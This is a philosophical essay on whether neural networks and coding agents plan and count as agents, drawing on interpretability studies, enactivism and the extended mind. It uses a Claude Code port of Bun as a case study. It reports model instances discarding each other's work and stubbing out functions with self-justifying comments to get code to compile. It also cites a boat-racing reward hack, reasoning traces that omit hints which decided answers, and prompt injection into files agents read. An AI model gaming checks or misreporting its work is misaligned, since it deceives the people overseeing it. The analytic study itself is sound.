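Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They described its activations in terms of features, which are patterns that tend to occur with something recognisable, such as a particular word. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending with "habit".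 When they added a "green" feature instead, the line ended with "green". Similar interventions at other positions did not change the ending.

This looks like a small plan, since a state representing the last word affects the words before it. Later studies examined how common such plans are in other models and separated two requirements of planning for a word, which *What's the plan?* (2026) calls forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents the goal word, or some property of it, at an earlier point. In backward planning, it writes the words in between so that they lead up to the goal. For example, if a model is going to answer a question with "elephant", it has to write "an" first rather than "a".

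*What's the plan?* reports evidence of both in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Adding a pattern that pushes the activations in a chosen direction, called steering, could change the rhyme or the answer. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* is more cautious.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if the same representation helps produce both the goal word and the words that prepare for it. Some models met this condition in easy cases. They had features for "accountant" that led them to write "an", and removing those features changed the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

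*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests backward planning in Qwen-3 models. Steering at the end of the first line towards a new rhyme changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion weights). The researchers then removed the final rhyme from the steered line and had the same model complete the line without steering. If the remaining words had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have used it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the model had previously rhymed successfully. Still, it suggests that the models selected a rhyme in advance but did little to choose words that led up to it.

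In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found an even larger gap between the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses. They tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and it did better in larger models. But when they replaced those activations with ones from another couplet, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match. The other models used the rhyme word in the first line when generating the rhyme.

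These findings are compatible with the success of steering in 23 models because the two methods test different things. Steering can push activations beyond their normal range, so it shows that a model is able to use information at the line break. Replacing the activations with those from another couplet is a better test of whether the model normally uses that information. The models in these replications are much smaller than the strongest commercial ones. Some signs of planning increase with size, so the largest models may plan further ahead, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

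### Rules of thumb and altered problems

Critics have called Othello-GPT a "bag of heuristics" because it seems to work out the state of the board from many local rules of thumb. But as Jenner and colleagues point out, tracking the current board differs from looking ahead to future moves. Even if the network tracked the board perfectly, that would not show that it plans.

Local rules are also compatible with planning. The Sokoban network builds its routes one square at a time. It uses the same connections everywhere on the board, so these steps combine into routes it has never encountered. By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues, cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found that language models can do sums with a collection of heuristics and no general method.

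One way to tell the difference is to alter the problem. Taufeeque and colleagues modified the last stage of the Sokoban network so that it could play on boards of any size. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 that were no larger. In simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 × 15 squares and failed on all larger ones, however long it waited, though a person who understood the game would have no trouble with a longer corridor. The limit does not seem to lie in the network's method, because when the researchers strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4 in the follow-up, the network solved a level of 40 × 40 squares.

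Researchers have tested language models on planning problems with the words changed. In Blocksworld, a standard planning task, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. A disguised version replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but keeps the problem's structure. The change makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues found that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In late 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues reported that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when the problems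 were disguised, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for other models.

The early failures were good evidence that those models relied heavily on familiar wording, but they are weak evidence about current models, and even GPT-5 is no longer among the newest. Success on such tests shows that a model using written reasoning can produce a correct plan. It does not show that the network held the plan before writing it down, or that it would stick to the plan while carrying it out.

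### Plans that consist of representations

The Sokoban results refute the claim that learned networks never contain plans, at least if a plan is a represented course of action that guides what a system does. The route activations stand for pushes that have not happened yet, and changing these activations changes which pushes the network makes. They can also be wrong, as when a route runs into a wall and the network has to replace it. They resemble intentions more than beliefs in that the network makes the boxes follow the route, although the route also has to fit the walls.

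These plans are still very different from the man's decision to go on holiday in April. His plan began with a vague goal, "some place with beautiful beaches", and he could keep that goal while he changed everything else. The Sokoban network's plans start with gaps between the path from the box and the path from the target, but even then they consist of particular moves on particular squares. Training also fixed the network's goal, so it never has to decide whether to solve the level.

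Rejecting representations makes the case for machine planning harder to make, because all the best evidence that learned networks plan consists in finding representations and showing that the networks use them. A representationalist such as Schlosser can accept this evidence, because he thinks that human plans are representations too. Anti-representationalists cannot easily accept it, because if human planning requires no representations, finding them in a network does not show that it does what people do. Kiverstein and Rietveld would treat them as a difference between computers and living things.

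The findings are also hard for anti-representationalists to explain away. Van Gelder denied that the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's speed, because the two affect each other all the time. But the Sokoban network's activations concern pushes up to 50 steps away, which cannot yet affect anything. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected cans as if it had a plan, although nothing inside it represented the steps. The Sokoban network's behavior alone might have been explained the same way, and only its representations show that it works differently.

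## Whether an agent must have a living body

Kiverstein and Rietveld hold that living systems have purposes because they need to keep themselves going, and many enactivists build this need into the definition of agency. They reject premise (1) of the argument against machine agency, but the requirements they replace it with may be harder for a learned network to meet. The Sokoban network learned to represent its route, but it did not learn to build or repair itself.

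### Three conditions on agency

By the 1990s, AI researchers and roboticists had proposed many definitions of an agent, most of which relied on unexplained notions such as "perceiving" or "goal". In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde identified what these definitions had in common. An agent is at least a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. They derived three conditions from this description and called them individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

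Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must define itself by marking itself off from its surroundings. They think people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts hold together and it does something its designers find useful. A desk, a lamp and a computer likewise form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an observer had to draw every agent's boundaries, someone else would have to draw the observer's, and so on without end. But this regress shows only that some individuals must exist without an observer's help. It does not rule out a robot agent whose boundaries are drawn by a person, as long as that person's own boundaries don't depend on an observer.

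Interactional asymmetry requires an agent to be the source of what passes between it and its surroundings. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Nor does the agent have to dominate the whole course of events, because a woman who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as one who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

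dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q contains all the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but the third does not, because in it the agent's state changes p, a part of Q, for a limited time. While the diver stands on the cliff, Q includes the solid ground under her feet. She removes that condition by pushing off, and gravity then pulls her down.

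Normativity requires an agent to regulate these changes by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they are not actions because she does not regulate them by any norm of her own. A system can also benefit by its own norms without acting. When a cat pulls her kitten close, the warmth meets the kitten's needs, but the mother is the source of the movement.

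### A bacterium in sugar water

Enactivists appeal to self-maintenance to explain how a system can have norms that nobody gave it. A living cell takes in molecules and turns them into its own parts, including a membrane that keeps the parts together so they can produce more. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, contrast this with a candle flame, which keeps itself going but does not produce the processes that maintain it or a boundary that controls what comes in. A cell that stops producing its parts falls apart, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar, for example, becomes food only in relation to a cell that can live on it.

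The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by comparing the present concentration with the concentration a moment ago. Suppose it meets concentrations of 10, 12 and 15 as it swims. The concentration is rising, so it continues in the same direction. If the next value is 14, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It cannot aim at the sugar, but it swims for longer when the concentration is rising, so it tends to move towards higher concentrations.

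Barandiaran and colleagues regard the bacterium's movement as a clear case of agency. The bacterium produces its own boundary and moves itself, and whether a movement succeeds depends on what the bacterium needs to survive. A cell does not act when molecules merely seep through its membrane until the concentrations balance, even though the result may be just as good for the cell.

Dretske and Butlin base agency on what a system has learned, whereas the enactive conditions concern how it is organised now. Under Butlin's account, bacteria are probably not agents, because they inherit their way of swimming rather than learn it, but the Sokoban network is an agent. Under the enactive conditions, bacteria are agents and the network is not.

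The conditions also do not require rejecting representations. The bacterium's record of the earlier concentration might be a very simple representation, and Schlicht and Starzak argue that one can trace intentionality back to self-production without settling whether its simplest forms involve representations. Someone could therefore accept that people plan using representations and still deny that a machine with similar representations is an agent, so experiments that find plans in a network's activations do not refute this objection.

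### Language models, condition by condition

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. They grant that the verdict depends on the theory, and that if thinking consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents.

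On individuality, they argue that a language model neither produces nor maintains itself. It is hard even to say what the individual would be. The weights transform whatever text comes in, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing. One set of weights can also serve thousands of conversations at once, and ending one makes no difference to the others.

Barandiaran and Almendros mention that models rely on people to keep them running, but newborn babies and patients in intensive care rely on people too, so this cannot be decisive. A better reason to deny that models are agents is that they make only text, while a patient's body still makes its own cells. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a model's activity does not directly affect the model, which is true when its weights are fixed but not during training. In one method they describe, a model criticises and revises its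 own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. The model's outputs therefore help to shape its weights, although the developers start and direct the process.

On normativity, they point out that a model does not risk falling apart if it answers badly, and that it is trained to reduce a measure of error that people chose. They also say that models can often find their mistakes when asked but do not notice them otherwise. This evidence has weakened because, as they acknowledge, developers now often build self-checking into models that reason in writing. Better self-checking would still not put anything at stake for the model. They grant that training has left a trace of human purposes in what models write, because people wrote the original text for their own purposes and further training keeps the answers within limits that people accept.

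Language models partly meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a model has no internal state of its own and only reacts to a prompt. But its output feeds back into its input, so they compare it to something that can reshape the slope as it rolls downhill. A coding agent meets the condition more fully than a chatbot because it produces more of its own input.

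Barandiaran and Almendros think that some norms need not serve metabolism. People also maintain themselves as "a mesh of habits", and a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right is trying to live up to an identity that has grown out of what she does. Someone who runs every morning maintains the habit by running and may lose it if she stops. A model with fixed weights has no habits in this sense, because its tendencies do not strengthen with use or fade without it. But a different kind of network might have them, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that changes to present designs could bring machines closer to living action.

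### What reward learning shares with enactivism

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, find that enactive principles partly match learning by reward. The two overlap on experience, because a system that learns by reward collects its own data by acting. Rafiee and Sutton contrast this with a system that has only watched traffic lights, which may predict that red follows yellow but has no basis for working out what to do if the light breaks.

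On autonomy, they distinguish a system's ability to evaluate its own behaviour from the origin of the standard it uses. The table shows their comparison.

| System | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labelled examples | It does not; someone compares its outputs with the labels. | The people who made the labels |
| Classical planning program | It checks whether it has reached the goal. | The goal it received in advance |
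| Control system, such as a thermostat | It keeps measuring its distance from a target. | The target it received in advance |
| System that learns by reward | It learns how good an action was from everything the action led to, including delayed effects. | The reward function |
| Living thing, according to enactivists | It responds to how well its activity is going. | Its need to maintain its own organisation |

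Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the networks that learn from examples, because these models imitate human text and rely on outside signals to evaluate their answers. This classification fits a model that has learned only to predict the next word, but a coding agent trained with rewards for completing whole tasks has some of the features in the fourth row.

The last two rows differ in where the standard comes from. *An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a network learned to play a boat-racing game but drove in circles to collect bonus points instead of racing. This met the standard that guided its learning but not the one its designers had in mind, so the two can differ. That does not make the points the network's own goal in the enactive sense, because collecting them did nothing to keep the network in existence.

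One might object that animals, such as Dretske's bird, do not choose what they find rewarding either. Enactivists can answer that the bird has a body that needs food, and that it would starve if its tastes led it away from food. If programmers reversed the sign of every reward, the network would learn the opposite behaviour and be no worse off. Researchers have also built systems that reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton see this as a step towards autonomy, but the standard for reward still does not arise from the system's own organisation.

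This answer is harder to defend for norms that people learn from others. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social norms come partly from outside, but a person makes such a norm her own by internalising it and acting on it. Her success or failure then affects her, for example by changing her social identity. A network in training also takes on a standard from outside, and its failures change its weights. If that is enough to internalise a norm, a network that kept learning while in use could have norms of its own. Enactivists would presumably reply that the network, unlike the person, has no existing self for the norm to become part of.

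### A body without life

Having a body is different from being alive. Rafiee and Sutton describe the enactive view that perceiving depends on knowing how one's movements change what one senses. For example, when a woman moves her eyes left, the things in her field of vision shift right. Nothing in this description requires metabolism, and a robot with a camera could learn the same relation.

Engineers already control robots with learned networks called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Suppose that such a robot sorts parcels and earned 1 point for each parcel in training. It has enough charge left to sort 20 parcels, but if it recharges first, it can sort 95 before its shift ends. It has learned to recharge only as a means to more points, although someone watching might think that it looks after itself. If its engineers had offered 200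 points for one urgent delivery that would drain the battery, it could have learned to make the delivery and stop. The robot also stays intact when its battery is flat, and someone can restart it a year later, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy eventually disintegrates.

The parcel robot has a body and moves itself, so it plausibly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry, but not the other two. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in a machine might concern its battery, its hardware or its learned abilities. The parcel robot example suggests that monitoring a battery is not enough. A robot that made and replaced its own worn parts would be closer to a cell. If a network lost its skills unless it used them, and looked for chances to use them, it would be closer to a person with habits.

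An agent in a simulated world can have a simulated body, such as that of a game creature that loses energy with every step and dies unless it finds food. Miller argues that agency requires the ability to sense and change the world one inhabits, and that an agent confined to a simple game can have only limited agency. One reason is that skills learned in games can be brittle. A program that had learned to play Breakout, in which the player hits a ball with a paddle, did badly after someone moved the paddle higher up the screen, while people adapted quickly. But people have years of experience outside the game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having a body.

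The game creature's death is only a rule in the program, and the same network can start another round immediately. A more detailed simulation could include simulated molecules that build a membrane, as some scientific models of simple cells do. Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is not restricted to living organisms, so they could not dismiss the simulated cell just because it contains no real molecules. They could object that the computer preserves the cell regardless of what the cell does. Barandiaran and Almendros seem to allow for such cases when they write that language models lack a living body, "real or simulated".

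A coding agent has no body in the ordinary sense, but it can read files, run commands and observe the results. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. If a coding agent also had to earn money to pay for its server, restored its own damaged files, and would disappear if it stopped doing these things, it would be closer to meeting the enactive conditions than the parcel robot, although it would have less of a body. Its dependence on servers built by people is not a strong objection, since animals also depend on oxygen that plants produce. It would matter more whether staying in existence set the agent's goals or was again only a means to a reward. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that a system able to create its own norms could revolt as well as accept people's commands, so the lack of this ability may be a deliberate safety feature.

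### Organisations without a metabolism

Companies, courts and charities seem to form intentions and carry them out, but none of them has a metabolism. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such groups can be agents in their own right, and that their attitudes need not match those of most members. Suppose three trustees of a charity agree to open a clinic only if there is both a need for one and enough money. Ana thinks there is both a need and enough money. Ben thinks there is a need but too little money, and Carla thinks there is enough money but no need. If they vote on the two questions separately, each gets a majority of two to one, so the charity decides to open the clinic even though Ben and Carla think it should not. The charity can then rent a building, hire nurses and turn down other projects, as someone who intended to open a clinic would.

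Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues from within enactivism that an agent need not be alive, although every agent so far has included something living. A group is not itself alive, but it can meet the three conditions for agency because its living members ensure that it does. Similarly, a person and the computer they use to solve a problem can form a single agent, but the person supplies its aims. Tomczyk does not think that every agent must include something living, and suggests that an artificial system could one day be autonomous without being biologically alive.

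If the charity replaced its trustees with three programs that voted in the same way, its procedure would not change. List and Pettit could still ask whether the whole system had goals, formed a picture of its circumstances and acted accordingly. For Tomczyk, the system would have lost the living members who made its aims its own. She would have to find another source of norms within it, perhaps the charity's efforts to stay solvent. Organisations maintain themselves in some ways, by recruiting members, raising money and enforcing their own rules, and it is not obvious that only living members could do these things.

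Tomczyk also discusses a point by Fred Cummins that weakens the individuality condition. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the kitten acts when its mother warms it. But if an observer treats the cat and her kittens as one system, the movement comes from inside it and serves its needs. One could also treat a company, its engineers, its data centres and its language models as one system that keeps itself going. That system might be an agent, but this would not make the model an agent, just as belonging to a family does not make the kitten one. Still, if an agent's boundaries depend partly on an observer's interests, enactivists cannot easily exclude artefacts on the ground that people set their boundaries.

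### Where norms come from and what action requires

Self-maintenance might explain how norms first arose even if not every agent needs it. Barandiaran and colleagues derive their three conditions from the ordinary idea of an action, and self-maintenance is not among them. They introduce it afterwards, when they show that a simple self-maintaining cell meets the conditions, and then include it in their definition of agency. But the cell example shows only that self-maintenance is one way to meet the conditions.

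Many human actions also do nothing for the agent's survival. A man on hunger strike refuses food intentionally, and he does it well by his own standard even as his body fails. Enactivists can explain this by the norms of his political identity, which he also maintains through his actions. This is reasonable, but it makes the connection between agency and metabolism indirect. Agency then depends on whether a system maintains some identity of its own, which a machine might do without being alive.

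Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a goal is a system's own only if the system has some concern about achieving it, and that only a system with something to lose can have this concern. Frankfurt and Butlin require less, and a game-playing network can plausibly meet their conditions. Enactivists reply that without a stake of its own, such a network succeeds or fails only according to the people who set the reward. But the Sokoban network replaces a blocked route with another whether or not anyone is watching, so it corrects itself by a standard even though it has nothing to lose if it fails.

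## Whether plans written outside the network are the system's own

The Sokoban network carries its plan from one move to the next in its activations, while a coding agent keeps much of its plan in a file. If this file is part of the agent, the agent has the kind of state that Schlosser thinks planning requires, a lasting representation that connects a decision with later steps. If the file is not part of the agent, the model may only be following written instructions, including some it wrote itself.

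### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers argue in *The extended mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include things outside her body. Gertler distinguishes two parts of their argument, one about outside processing and one about outside beliefs. The first part uses the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that if turning the shape in the head is part of thinking, so is turning it on the screen for the same purpose.

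The second part concerns Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for Inga. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks there.

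Otto's entry is a representation, and Clark and Chalmers deny only that it has to be in his head, so their view is not a form of anti-representationalism. Someone who agrees with Schlosser that planning requires representations could therefore look for a machine's plans in its files as well as its activations.

Clark and Chalmers do not think that a person believes everything she could look up. They mention four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

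1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure about the fourth, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memory.

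### An agent's files

If the harness puts the whole task list into the model's input at every step, the list meets the first two conditions at least as well as Otto's notebook does, because Otto has to remember to look. Memory files, which an agent keeps from one job to the next, are a less clear case because some harnesses load them automatically while others leave the model to open the right one. Clark and Chalmers consider someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking his personal organiser, and they think its contents count less clearly as his beliefs. The same would apply to the notes of an agent that often starts work without opening them.

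Whether an agent automatically endorses its files depends on its training. A coding agent reads a lot of text by other people, and an attacker can plant instructions in it. An agent that treated everything it read as its own plan would be easy to hijack, so developers have a reason to make models suspicious of what they read. This suspicion does not have to rule out the files as the agent's own plans, because Otto would also question an entry in someone else's handwriting. But he can recognise his own handwriting, while a model may not be able to tell its own notes from a stranger's unless the harness marks where each text came from.

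Nobody knows whether language models are conscious, so nobody can say whether they meet the fourth condition as it stands. A weaker version would require only that an entry be there because the agent settled on it. A list that the agent wrote after comparing several ways of doing the job might meet this version, but a file of instructions from the user would not.

Even if the files met all four conditions, Otto's case would not settle whether the system plans. Otto already had beliefs, desires and plans before he bought a notebook. His case may show how an existing mind can extend into a notebook, but not that a notebook and a mindless reader together make up a mind. Whether a language model has a mind is in dispute. A defense of machine planning based on the extended mind therefore has to show that the model, harness and files together do what intentions do for people, such as ruling out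 conflicting options.

Carter and Andrada (2024), in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, apply the argument to long actions. Suppose, as Anscombe thought, that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. Inga is driving from New York to Los Angeles, which takes about 50 hours. She cannot think about her destination the whole time, so for much of the journey her knowledge of what she is doing must be stored in memory. Otto makes the same journey, but uses his notebook to stay on the right motorway in Missouri. Carter and Andrada argue that if stored knowledge is enough for Inga, it should be enough for Otto. Similarly, a coding agent that has been working for three hours may depend on its list to keep track of the whole job. But the example assumes that Otto is capable of acting intentionally in the first place.

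### Being coupled and having borrowed meaning

In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa attribute the popularity of the extended view to two mistakes. Its supporters confuse being coupled to something with being part of it, and they neglect the question of what makes a process cognitive. Their *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* illustrates the first mistake with a joke: asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Similarly, Otto may rely on his notebook without the notebook being part of his memory.

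In a passage quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark says that it seems almost unintelligible to call a single part of a system cognitive, whether the part is a pencil or a neuron. He therefore does not have to say that the pencil thinks, just as a neuron does not believe anything although it is part of someone who does. Clark and Chalmers also argue that the notebook entry plays the same role as Inga's memory, so they do not rely on coupling alone. This defence presupposes something like functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does in the system it belongs to. Wheeler says it is more or less the received view that the extended mind and functionalism go together. Someone who thinks that only living things have minds will reject both.

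The second objection, from Adams and Aizawa, is that cognition must involve content that does not come from convention. "WC" stands for a toilet only because people have agreed that it does, and the words in Otto's notebook also get their meaning by convention. They argue that brain states do not get their meaning this way, because nobody can pick out the relevant state to assign it a meaning. Clark objects that people can reason with mental images of overlapping circles, in which the overlap stands for the members two sets share only by convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, and that the mental image may get its content in some other way.

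Adams and Aizawa do not insist that every part of a cognitive process have underived content, so the notebook's borrowed meaning alone does not rule out a process that runs through both Otto's brain and his notebook. They add that brains and tools process information according to different principles, and that psychologists have found laws of memory that hold for brains. Clark suggests that a broader description, in terms of storing and retrieving information, might cover both. His longer reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) raises a different objection, that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how anything gets underived content.

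A coding agent's list is in English, so its meaning is as conventional as that of Otto's notes. But no convention makes the route activations in the Sokoban network stand for pushes, and researchers discovered what they stood for only by examining the network after training. If states can get content from the functions that learning gives them, a trained network may have underived content. Adams and Aizawa's condition would then exclude the agent's file from its mind, but perhaps not the activations that occur when the model reads the file. Those activations do not last from one job to the next, so the only lasting part of the plan would still be the file, whose meaning is derived.

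### Porting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which much of the plan was stored in files. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 he used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account is not independent. However, Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that it runs on the Rust version of Bun.

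Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to several instances of the model. At peak, about 64 instances were working at once. Typically one instance wrote code and two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong. Another instance then applied the corrections.

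Before any of this, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide called PORTING.md. A workflow then produced a second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, which recorded how the new program should manage the memory behind each piece of data. Claude instances reviewed both files, then Sumner read them and tried them on three code files before going on to the rest.

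No single instance had the whole plan. Sumner had decided to translate everything at once and stay close to the original, but most of the details were in the two guides. An instance working on one file had only the parts of the plan included in its input. The guides remained as one instance replaced another, but other checks also kept the project on track. Reviewers compared the new code with the old, and Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks, worked with either version. Sumner also watched the output and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong. The project's stability is therefore not evidence that any instance was committed to finishing it.

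Two of these changes show how much the work depended on written instructions. About two minutes into the main translation, one instance ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in a folder. Another brought them back, and then a command discarded changes. The instances were sharing the folder, so they were interfering with one another's work. Sumner had Claude add an instruction never to use such commands, and the problem did not recur. Later, some instances got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he writes that this behavior stopped a few hours after that one prompt edit.

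Not every written plan had such an effect. One instance set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. The original value was 2,048 or more in some places, and nobody replaced the 64 before the code was merged into the main version. Bun could therefore keep track of only 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and it crashed on some real projects. Like a diary entry, the comment recorded what was to happen later, but no loop made anyone read it at the right time. By Clark and Chalmers's first condition, it was not a good candidate for part of anyone's plan.

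Sumner did not test what would happen if someone secretly changed the porting guide. If someone had replaced one workable Rust pattern in the guide with another, the translated files would probably have used the new pattern, because reviewers were checking the code against the guide. If the new pattern had changed what Bun did, reviewers might have noticed a conflict with the original code, and the tests would probably have caught some of the errors. Individual instances thus seem to have relied on the guide much as Otto relies on his notebook, but the project as a whole had ways to discover that the guide was wrong.

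### Changing the plan to see what follows

The case of Twin Otto suggests a way to test whether a written plan governs an agent. Researchers can change the plan between two steps and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. Suppose an agent's list ends with "delete the old module", and the agent deletes the module in 95 of 100 runs. In another 100 runs, researchers change the line to "keep the old module" before the agent reaches it, and the agent deletes the module only 5 times. Changing the entry has lowered the deletion rate by 90 percentage points. If the agent had still deleted the module 93 times, the list would have almost no effect, and the agent would be deciding on some other basis, such as the user's original request.

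If changing a line in the agent's list makes a large difference to what it does, the agent relies on the text, but so would any program that follows written instructions. Researchers should therefore also put the changed line into a file that belongs to another programmer. If the agent follows that file just as readily, its own list has no special role. They could also make a change that conflicts with the rest of the plan, such as an instruction to keep a module that the agent has just replaced. A woman who found a note in her diary to cancel her trip to Lisbon, and couldn't remember deciding to, would wonder how it got there. An agent that questioned the odd entry and followed the sensible ones would be a better candidate for having a plan than one that followed every entry. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that a stranger had slipped into his notebook.

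The same method works for a reasoning trace, the text that many current models write before they answer. In 2025, Paul Bogdan and colleagues compared the answers a model reached after writing a given sentence with those it reached after writing one with a different meaning instead. They found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the answer, typically those in which the model planned its next steps or went back on an earlier step. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in the same year that when a model could not do a task without writing out its reasoning, it struggled to hide what it was doing from someone reading the trace.

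Other results show that a trace can leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The model that Okcu and colleagues tested had usually settled on a move well before it announced one. Most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit sums followed faulty written steps.

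These findings are compatible, because text can influence a decision without reporting everything else that influenced it. People also leave out some of their reasons, and a plan need not contain the reasons for it. The sums are harder to reconcile with the idea that written steps govern the answer, but they may be easy enough for the model to do without the steps. Written reasoning probably governs the answer most in the long jobs for which an agent needs a plan, because these involve more intermediate results than the network can work out in one go.

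### Whose plan it is

On the extended view, the AI can also be part of a person. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains, bodies and tools, and that generative AI is a further step. He discusses a study which found that Go players' moves became more original after programs had surpassed the best humans. He also thinks people will have to get better at judging when to trust such systems. None of this requires the AI to have intentions, since it helps the person form and carry out her own.

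Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, takes a similar position. He argues that language models are neither artificial agents nor mere tools, but extend human agency because they affect what people can do and what they decide to do. Machines, in his view, have no intentions themselves. He concludes that responsibility should concern people and AI together. But he points out that a language model, unlike a notebook, responds to its user, and that companies often design such systems to serve commercial interests. If an assistant steers its user towards what its maker sells, it may be extending the maker's agency rather than the user's.

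Noller gives a reason to study people and AI together, but only weakly supports the claim that the AI has no intentions of its own. An employee can extend her employer's agency and still intend things herself. The two ways of applying the extended view are therefore compatible, and in the Bun port, one file is a candidate for both. PORTING.md came out of a conversation with Sumner, who read and approved it, so it may have been part of his plan. The instances could readily consult it and relied on it, so it may have been part of their plan too.

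The code itself fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions much less well. Sumner did not automatically endorse what the instances wrote, since he had at least two other instances review every change. He read a lot of the code, but one person can't take in more than a million lines in 11 days. If the instances were part of his mind, he was translating Zig whenever he slept and they kept working. It seems more natural to say that he had Bun translated, as someone can have a house built.

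Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari (2023), in *Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices*, warn against identifying an agent by how much it contributes. Clay affects how a potter's hands move, but this does not make the clay an agent. They think agency depends on how a system is organised, and they apply the enactive conditions of individuality, asymmetry and normativity. By this standard, Sumner is the only clear agent in the project, and the fact that the model wrote most of the code is weak evidence that it is an agent too. If an agent does not have to maintain itself, there are several candidates.

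| Candidate | Contribution to the port | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They produced the output of every instance. | The same weights wrote the code and attacked it, and could serve unrelated jobs at the same time. |
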